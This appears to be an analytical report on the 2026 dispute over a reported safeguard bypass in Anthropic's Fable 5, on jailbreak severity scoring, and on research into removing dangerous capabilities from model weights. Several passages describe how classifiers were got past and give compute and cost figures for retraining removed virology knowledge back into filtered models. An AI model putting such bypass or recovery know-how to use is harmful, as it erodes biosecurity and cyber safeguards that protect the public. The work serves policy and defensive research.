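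The two sides describe the next day, Friday 12 June, differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic says a formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order went further than the withdrawn 2025 framework, which controlled the transfer of weights but left foreign customers free to use hosted models.

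CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not itself require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its tiers separated vetted organisations from the general public, and both groups included non-Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

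### What the bypass gave its users

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that bypassing the safeguards could turn the public version into the restricted one. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government described the finding as a way to give Fable "Mythos-level capabilities". An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a senior White House official who called export controls "a last resort".

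Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had unlocked no special capabilities. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It placed the behaviour inside the safety margin, as routine defensive work that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution.

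Outside experts largely agreed with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's findings, as saying that the researchers had run the ordinary cycle of finding, fixing and testing flaws, and that this was not a bypass. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter against the restrictions. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports nearly 150 signatories. They argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. This gives Anthropic's claim some support beyond its own tests, although Moussouris had read the findings at Anthropic's invitation.

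Moussouris also objected to the use of export controls. Writing for Luta Security, she recalls that the Wassenaar group's 2013 controls on "intrusion software" were worded so broadly that they covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that later helped win exemptions for defensive work, and she expected the new restrictions to hamper defenders in the same way. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* adds that some export-control specialists doubted the government's legal authority to impose the new restrictions.

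Much of the disagreement was about what to measure. Anthropic and its defenders measured what this bypass gave its users and found that they could have got it elsewhere. The officials seem to have worried more about what the next bypass might give, since only the safeguards kept the public from using the full model. On that view, even a harmless demonstration matters, because it shows that a safeguard can fail within days of release.

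How much a bypass shows depends on which request got through. A classifier makes most of its errors on borderline requests, so letting one through is weak evidence that it would also allow a request to build a working attack. The NSA's reported conclusion would be stronger evidence if the agency had bypassed the safeguards on the dangerous tasks. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. It also warned that withdrawing models over such a finding would halt nearly all releases across the industry, because every current safeguard is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

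### Mythos 5 returned first

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" in the United States. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the department's letter mentioned no change to its restrictions on Fable 5, which stayed offline. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, therefore became available again before Fable 5 did.

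This order suggests that the government trusted a list of approved users more than a classifier on a model open to the public. Wingrove and Metz similarly infer that it remained wary of making the technology widely available, even with Anthropic's limits. But other explanations are possible. A short list of American organisations made it much easier to control foreign access, and defenders of important systems had a strong claim to get access first. Anthropic was also preparing a new classifier for Fable 5, which Mythos 5 may not have needed. It was unclear at the time what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

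Some in the industry approved of restricting Mythos 5 this way. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI, who called a controlled release to vetted US organisations "the right model", as long as the access controls remained disciplined over time.

The department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide but Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future model releases, and report malicious activity. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* notes that OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's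 request.

The episode left the general rule unsettled. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute. Without such a process, a developer cannot know in advance how small a bypass might lead the government to restrict its model.

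### The new classifier

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic's post gives only "over 99%".) Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that the NSA reportedly believed someone could remove.

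The block rate applies to one known technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If 1% of attempts succeeded independently, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Repeated attempts still raise the chance of success, so the provider also needs logs to notice them and close the account.

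Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, because the blocked behaviour was part of their ordinary work.

### A scale for judging bypasses

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

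| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

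An assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

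Capability gain is relative to other tools, so the same behaviour can score differently over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could have found it would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, there was little or no capability gain, so the finding would have scored CJS-0 or slightly higher. The scale therefore builds in Anthropic's side of the June dispute. It rates a known jailbreak and gives little weight to what that jailbreak implies about undiscovered ones. An official worried about undiscovered jailbreaks could use the power to raise a score, but the draft includes no measure of how much a small failure should lower confidence in the safeguards as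 a whole. The score also depends on which tools the assessor uses for comparison, so it would be more credible if someone other than the developer made the comparison.

### Later changes to the limits

Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards first. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a laboratory result or help a student. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

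Most of the improvement came from requests that were easy to recognise as harmless once Anthropic had described them properly. The remaining requests are harder, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and which one may not be clear from the text. Anthropic intends to serve professional researchers through a trusted access programme that checks who they are, so in this field it is relying on vetting users where it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

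Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed on 1 September, are again one model with two levels of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public version is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 because of a report that it had identified vulnerabilities.

Anthropic expects users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop comes from Anthropic allowing a task it used to block, so the figure does not measure how much better the classifier has become at telling requests apart. Anthropic also reports in its documentation for the new version that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyber work, and that the classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus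 5.

The logging also changed, because some business customers had objected to the 30-day retention. Anthropic designed a system in which customers store the records on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. In those cases, Anthropic has less to examine afterwards and depends more on the classifiers catching an attack while it happens.

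All these adjustments are made outside the model, so they offer no protection if the weights leave Anthropic's computers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's would also have Mythos 5. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities through a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe such states were prioritizing this.

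## Changing the model so that it can do less

A developer that wants to publish a model, or to limit the harm if someone steals it, must build limits on the model's abilities into the weights rather than rely on classifiers. The developer can retrain a finished model, cut parts out of it, train a new model on its outputs, or control what a model learns from the start. Any of these methods can make a model worse at a chosen task, but they differ in how much training it takes to restore the ability and how much useful ability is lost along with the dangerous one.

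Most experiments on these methods follow the same pattern. Researchers choose a forget set, which is material the model should handle badly, and a retain set, which it should still handle well. They apply the method and test the model on both. Then they train the altered model further on material like the forget set and record how much training it takes to perform as well as an unaltered one. They usually report this amount in tokens or in training steps, where a step is one update of the weights after a batch of examples.

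The forget sets are nearly always harmless stand-ins, such as Korean or multiplication. The one closest to real danger is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects closely related to weapons work. A low score shows that a model lacks certain facts, but it is weaker evidence that the model couldn't help with an attack, which also takes planning and practical skill.

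### Narrow fine-tuning

Most specialised models are general-purpose models that a developer has fine-tuned for one task, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark note in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). To make a medical assistant, for example, a developer trains the parent model on good medical answers until it answers well enough itself. This training rewards medical skill but does not penalise other skills, so the model mostly keeps them.

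*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place. A little training on a related task revives abilities that seemed to be lost. Some unrelated skills may still get worse, but the developer doesn't choose which. Narrow fine-tuning can make a product better at its intended task, but it is a poor way to limit what else the product can do.

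Fine-tuning can also undo limits that someone else put in. O'Brien and colleagues took models with a safeguard called circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, and trained them further on ordinary encyclopedia text. The safeguard quickly stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with dangerous biology. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own records might disable the safeguard without knowing it.

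### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that makes a finished model worse on the forget set while holding its performance on the retain set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three versions. Each minimises a sum of two terms, one for each set:

- Gradient difference minimises −L(forget) + L(retain), where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly.
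- Maximum entropy replaces the first term with one that pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability, so that its output on the forget set carries no information.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the signals inside the network. It pushes them in a random direction when the model reads forget material, and keeps them close to their original values when it reads retain material.

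Circuit breaking resembles RMU, except that it turns the internal signals at right angles to what they were.

Unlearning is cheap because the developer needs labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the original training data. It can also look very effective. In one test, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from models that had learned arithmetic, while keeping addition and subtraction. After maximum entropy training, a model got 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems right and 80% of the addition and subtraction problems. RMU did worse on both, at 6.8% and 62%.

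However, further training quickly restores the removed ability. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. The model returned to its original level on biology after 50 training steps on about 13 million tokens of biology text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undo the effects of existing methods of this kind.

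An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. This is the best result one could hope for from unlearning. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

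A third network, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The difference must therefore come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. Comparing the models' answers before the retraining would not have revealed it.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a network, such as individual neurons, the small units that combine incoming numbers into one output. The developer switches off each neuron in turn and measures how much performance on the wanted task drops. The developer then deletes the neurons that matter least and trains the smaller network on that task to repair the damage. If each skill had its own neurons, this would turn a general-purpose model directly into a narrow one.

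Michaud and colleagues tested this with puzzles simple enough to analyse. The network reads a row of zeros and ones. Some of the digits specify which puzzle to solve, and the answer is whether certain other digits contain an odd or an even number of ones. A simple puzzle uses a few digits, and a composite puzzle uses the digits of several simple puzzles.

Researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then pruned them to keep only the ability to solve one family. The two skills had often become entangled. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the skill they wanted, a little retraining brought back part of the other. How much came back varied with the network's random starting values, so a developer could not have relied on a good result.

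A further round of training before pruning solved the problem in these small networks. It used only the wanted puzzles and added a penalty on the weights:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

Here g is one neuron and each θ_i is a weight attached to it. Because the penalty depends on the size of each neuron's weights as a group, training tends to shut some neurons down instead of shrinking all of them a little. After this treatment, the researchers could prune more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted puzzles at any level of pruning.

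The results for a real language model are harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. Its performance dropped sharply, then recovered with some extra training on Python. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch or distilling one. But after a moderate amount of retraining, models with randomly deleted neurons did about as well as models with the least useful neurons deleted. There seems to have been no separate set of Python neurons to keep.

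The experiment showed that pruning can make a model smaller with little loss of performance on its main task. It did not test what else the pruned model could do, so it is unclear whether the model also became narrower.

### Distillation into a new network

In distillation, a new model, called the student, learns to match the probability that its parent gives to each possible next token. This is useful after unlearning because the knowledge that unlearning fails to remove stays in the parent's weights but hardly shows in its outputs, so the student picks up little of it.

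Lee and colleagues unlearned a skill in a parent model, then trained a student with random starting weights to copy the parent on ordinary, unlabelled text. On both Korean and arithmetic, the students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than their parents. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model that had never been trained on the data to be forgotten. The outcome depends on how well the unlearning worked, and RMU's poor result in arithmetic carried over to its students.

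Training a student from nothing costs far more than unlearning alone. As a cheaper alternative, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model's weights partially and used distillation to repair them:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

θ_suppressed stands for the weights after unlearning, N for random noise and β for its strength. The developer sets α between 0 and 1. At 0 the weights do not change, and at 1 nothing of them survives. A higher α made the skill harder to recover and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute.

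On a ready-made model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, the advantage was smaller. The method slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, but it lowered the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think this was because they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the original training had used. A developer with the full training data might lose less, but the researchers lacked the resources to test this.

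Their student models were the same size as the parents, but developers mostly distil to get a smaller model, which loses abilities because it has less room for them. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes distilling the genome model of the same name into a compact tool for studying how DNA folds inside a cell, which needs 500 times less time and memory. A student this specialised can probably do little else, although its makers were aiming for speed, not safety.

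### Training on one field from the start

Training a narrow model only on the material it needs would be simpler, but some skills may be very hard to learn that way. Michaud and colleagues showed this with four simple puzzles of four digits each and a composite puzzle that used all sixteen digits. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of all five puzzles, and 27 learned the composite one within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite puzzle alone, with the same number of composite examples in each batch as before, and none had learned it after two billion.

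Michaud and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on the mixture works out the four small answers first and then combines them. A network trained only on the composite puzzle is not trained to find the intermediate steps, so it has to learn a rule about sixteen digits at once. By analogy, a programming assistant may need broad training to become good at programming. They warn that their task is contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad range of text.

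Genome models show that narrow training can work when a field has plenty of its own data. *GENERator* (2025) describes a model trained only on the DNA of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants, animals and fungi. The model generates eukaryotic sequences well without training on any bacterial or viral sequences.

Narrow training can also leave a gap in what a model can do. *GENEB* (2026) compares genome models, including one with 7 billion parameters trained only on prokaryotes (bacteria and similar organisms). That model failed badly on eukaryotic tasks that depend on machinery prokaryotes lack. It was the only model of its kind in the comparison, and fine-tuning might have closed part of the gap.

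A general-purpose language model cannot be narrow in this way and still be useful for many things. Its developer can instead train it on nearly everything except the dangerous material.

### Filtering the training data

The most thorough public test of this approach is O'Brien and colleagues'. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text related to biological threats from the data of some of them. Their filter has two stages:

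1. A program looks for terms from a list that another AI model drew up from biology papers. It keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the total.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges likely to be dangerous.

The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Shilov and colleagues report that when the biology classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, its precision is only 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

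A model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but they did beat chance on ordinary multiple choice, where circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did.

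The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability, though the researchers warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

The main advantage of filtering was its resistance to retraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training on biology text, more than ten times what the alternatives could withstand. Training on the encyclopedia text that had disabled circuit breaking did not affect them either.

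The 305 million tokens are still a small amount of training, about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100 for someone who has the right text and the skill to use it.

O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the bigger obstacle. The fairly harmless WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty would stop many individuals but probably not a state.

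Filtering also has limits that depend on what the developer wants to remove. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. They also tried adding false documents about biological threats, hoping to make the real facts harder to relearn, but found no convincing benefit.

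If filtering works best on precise facts, hacking may be harder to filter out than virology, because much of breaking into software is ordinary programming skill, which the developer wants the model to keep. The experiments on filtering covered biology, so there is little evidence on whether hacking is harder to filter out.

### Genome and protein models as the hard case

Models of DNA and proteins are a hard test of data filtering because developers usually publish the weights, the models are small enough for many laboratories to retrain, and the data that was filtered out is often in public databases.

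Evo 2 is the best-known example. Arc Institute and its partners trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life and published versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, so that the public model would not help anyone design a human virus. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports their finding that this made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and predicting their properties.

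*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the ability would return after further training on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better, fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on those genomes. On 12 viruses held back from that training, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not significantly better than the 3.73 of a control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria.

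Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify which mutations help the COVID-19 virus to escape antibodies, although it had not been trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original Evo 2 was no better than guessing and the retrained version scored 0.59. EVEscape, an existing tool made for this task, scored 0.8, so someone who wanted only this ability would have done better with EVEscape. Black and colleagues did not test whether the retrained model could design viruses. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA it could read at once, which may have limited its performance.

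A second group found a faster recovery, using a less demanding measure. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of whether Evo 2 could model excluded sequences after training on related ones. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that this took 50 steps, or less than an hour on a single H100, a processor common in AI data centres. The second group also examined the model's internal signals, and Princeton CITP concludes that the model had retained some of the dangerous knowledge all along.

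Neither study could establish how much of the lost ability had returned, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training their own protein models in pairs, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without. They used the published ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with size. As the unfiltered model grew from the smallest size to the largest, it became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered model made only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the improvement on other proteins. (The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%.)

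The loss was very uneven between viruses. About 77.5% of the largest model's decline in modelling viral proteins came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Its predictions of mutation effects hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. A developer that filters out all viruses may therefore get much less protection against some of them than the average suggests.

Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The table gives the compute, in exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations), needed to restore the ability to model viral sequences.

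| Parameters | Compute for full recovery |
|---|---|
| 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOP |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOP |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOP |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOP |

The last row corresponds to 12–20 hours on one H100, or $47–79. Training the 3-billion-parameter model took about 5,700 exaFLOP (compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens). Recovery used 0.2% to 0.5% of that, far below the one third that the European Commission uses as an indicator of a significant modification.

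The cost of retraining rises with the size of the model, which favours the developer. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models also needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, which contradicts an earlier result by Rathi and Radford (2026) for language models. But even 100 times the highest cost they measured would be only about $8,000. The retrained models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to someone interested in viruses.

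GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data is public and the model's weights are open, filtering training data slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It adds that retraining a model has historically taken time and skill. AI systems that write and run code could make that skill less of a barrier.

Filtering makes a model less useful to legitimate users too. Black and colleagues point out that a model that is bad at virology is worse at helping to design vaccines, particularly in a pandemic, when speed matters most.

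### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Pruning often fails because a network spreads its skills across shared neurons. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by controlling during training where the network stores chosen knowledge. Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version and used it to remove biology from their Wikipedia model. It works as follows:

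1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for biology. In this model, it was 1 of 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
2. When the model reads text labelled as biology, the developer lets the text change only the reserved weights.
3. When the model reads text labelled as safe, the developer switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
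4. On text without a confident label, training proceeds normally.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in full. With gradient routing, a missed document still mostly changes the reserved weights, because the related knowledge is already there.

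Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A smaller share leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

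For the Wikipedia model, the researchers expressed each loss of ability as an equivalent reduction in training compute. A figure of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model could have reached the same level with 38% less training compute. They compared gradient routing with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

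| Subject | Gradient routing | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Neighbouring sciences | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | 10% gain | 15% gain |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because the freed compute was used to train them on other articles. Gradient routing removed slightly more knowledge of biology than the strict filter did and much less knowledge of the neighbouring sciences, but it slightly reduced knowledge of everything else.

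It was no harder to reverse than the strict filter. Both models regained their biology knowledge after 350 training steps on about 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 325 steps for the weak filter and 50 for unlearning with RMU. The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning it took about two-thirds as much text.

The most useful feature for tiered access may be that one training run produces two models. The version from before the last step has knowledge of biology, and the developer could offer it to vetted researchers. The version from after that step is for the public. Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two would have different weights, so someone who stole the public version would not get the other.

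There is a trade-off between how well the full version learns biology and how completely that knowledge can be removed. With the strictest settings, the full version learned biology so inefficiently that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. With looser settings, it was much better at biology, and the researchers could still remove most of the knowledge afterwards.

All of these results come from models far smaller than the ones companies sell, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues cite later work on this family of methods by Roland and colleagues (2026), which used language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

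### Knowledge supplied from outside

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and had models answer them with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and draw conclusions from it. A search tool has the same effect, because it puts the passages it finds into the prompt.

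Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the answer was in the supplied text. It disrupts the way a model processes dangerous biology, so the models often still failed. Adding it to a filtered model therefore partly offsets this weakness of filtering. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

How serious the gap is depends on the material. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a large technical literature, where the user may need the model to connect and explain many papers.

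Shilov and colleagues expect gradient routing to have the same weakness. Genome models may also have it. Arc Institute reports that Evo 2 can make predictions from examples in its prompt, but this does not yet show that a user could restore its missing knowledge of viruses this way.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider hosting a model could keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The public and vetted researchers would then use the same filtered model, and the provider would control access to the database instead of relying on the model to withhold sensitive information.

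### The methods compared

The figures below for the effort needed to recover removed capabilities come from models of different sizes and different forget sets. Only those for RMU, gradient routing and the filters on the Wikipedia model come from the same experiment.

| Method | What it removes | Further training that restores it | Useful ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning | Very little | A few examples may be enough | Unplanned; can also undo earlier safeguards |
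| Unlearning | Performance on the forget set, with traces left in the weights | 50 steps and 13 million tokens for RMU on the Wikipedia model | Varies; accuracy on the wanted arithmetic was 80% with maximum entropy and 62% with RMU |
| Pruning | Unpredictable, because skills share neurons | A little, in some puzzle networks; no recovery after training with the penalty | Little on the wanted task after repair; the rest untested in language models |
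| Unlearning followed by distillation | The same performance, and most of the traces | Much more than unlearning alone; sometimes close to a filtered model | Academic test score 4.88% lower for Gemma-2-2B |
| Data filtering, language models | Specific facts, unless someone supplies them in the prompt | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or less than $100 with the right text; 325–350 steps on the Wikipedia model | None found on general tests; neighbouring sciences suffer under a strict filter |
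| Data filtering, protein models | Part of the ability on viral proteins, mostly for retroviruses | $47–79 for 3 billion parameters | Almost none on other proteins; less help with vaccines |
| Gradient routing | Slightly more than filtering, even with labelling mistakes | 350 steps and 92 million tokens on the Wikipedia model | Equal to 5% less compute for general knowledge and 38% less for neighbouring sciences |

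## What validation can and cannot prove about a narrow product

A developer that sells a narrow product claims that the product does its stated job well. If the developer also treats narrowness as a reason to admit more users, it is claiming that nobody can get the product to do anything else of concern. Validation supports the first claim because it tests the product against its stated use. It is weak evidence for the second because testers mostly give the product the inputs its makers expect.

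OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports separate tests of the model's usefulness and of abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. Rosalind is a biology model that OpenAI made by training its general-purpose GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI compared the two models' usefulness on drug chemistry, genomics and laboratory work, where Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. These usefulness tests could not have shown that Rosalind's abilities were limited to biology, and in fact its abilities outside biology are comparable to GPT-5.5's.

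### How the FDA ties authorisation to intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks performance claims for medical devices, including software. Under a route called 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The FDA then clears the device for stated "indications for use", which specify the patients and the purpose.

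UpDoc, an app the FDA cleared in December 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take under a plan their doctor has entered. The FDA cleared it as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin calculator. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company submitted studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the app safely, along with documents on the software's design, testing, risks and cybersecurity. The FDA marked clinical studies as "not applicable".

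Patients can report their readings to the UpDoc app by talking or typing. The law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's summary doesn't mention a language model and describes no attempt to make the conversational part do anything unrelated to diabetes. The FDA had to decide only whether UpDoc was as safe and effective as d-Nav for the same use.

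UpDoc's design still provides some containment. A patient who gets the language model to produce strange answers cannot change the dosing formula, although the model could in principle misreport a reading or a dose.

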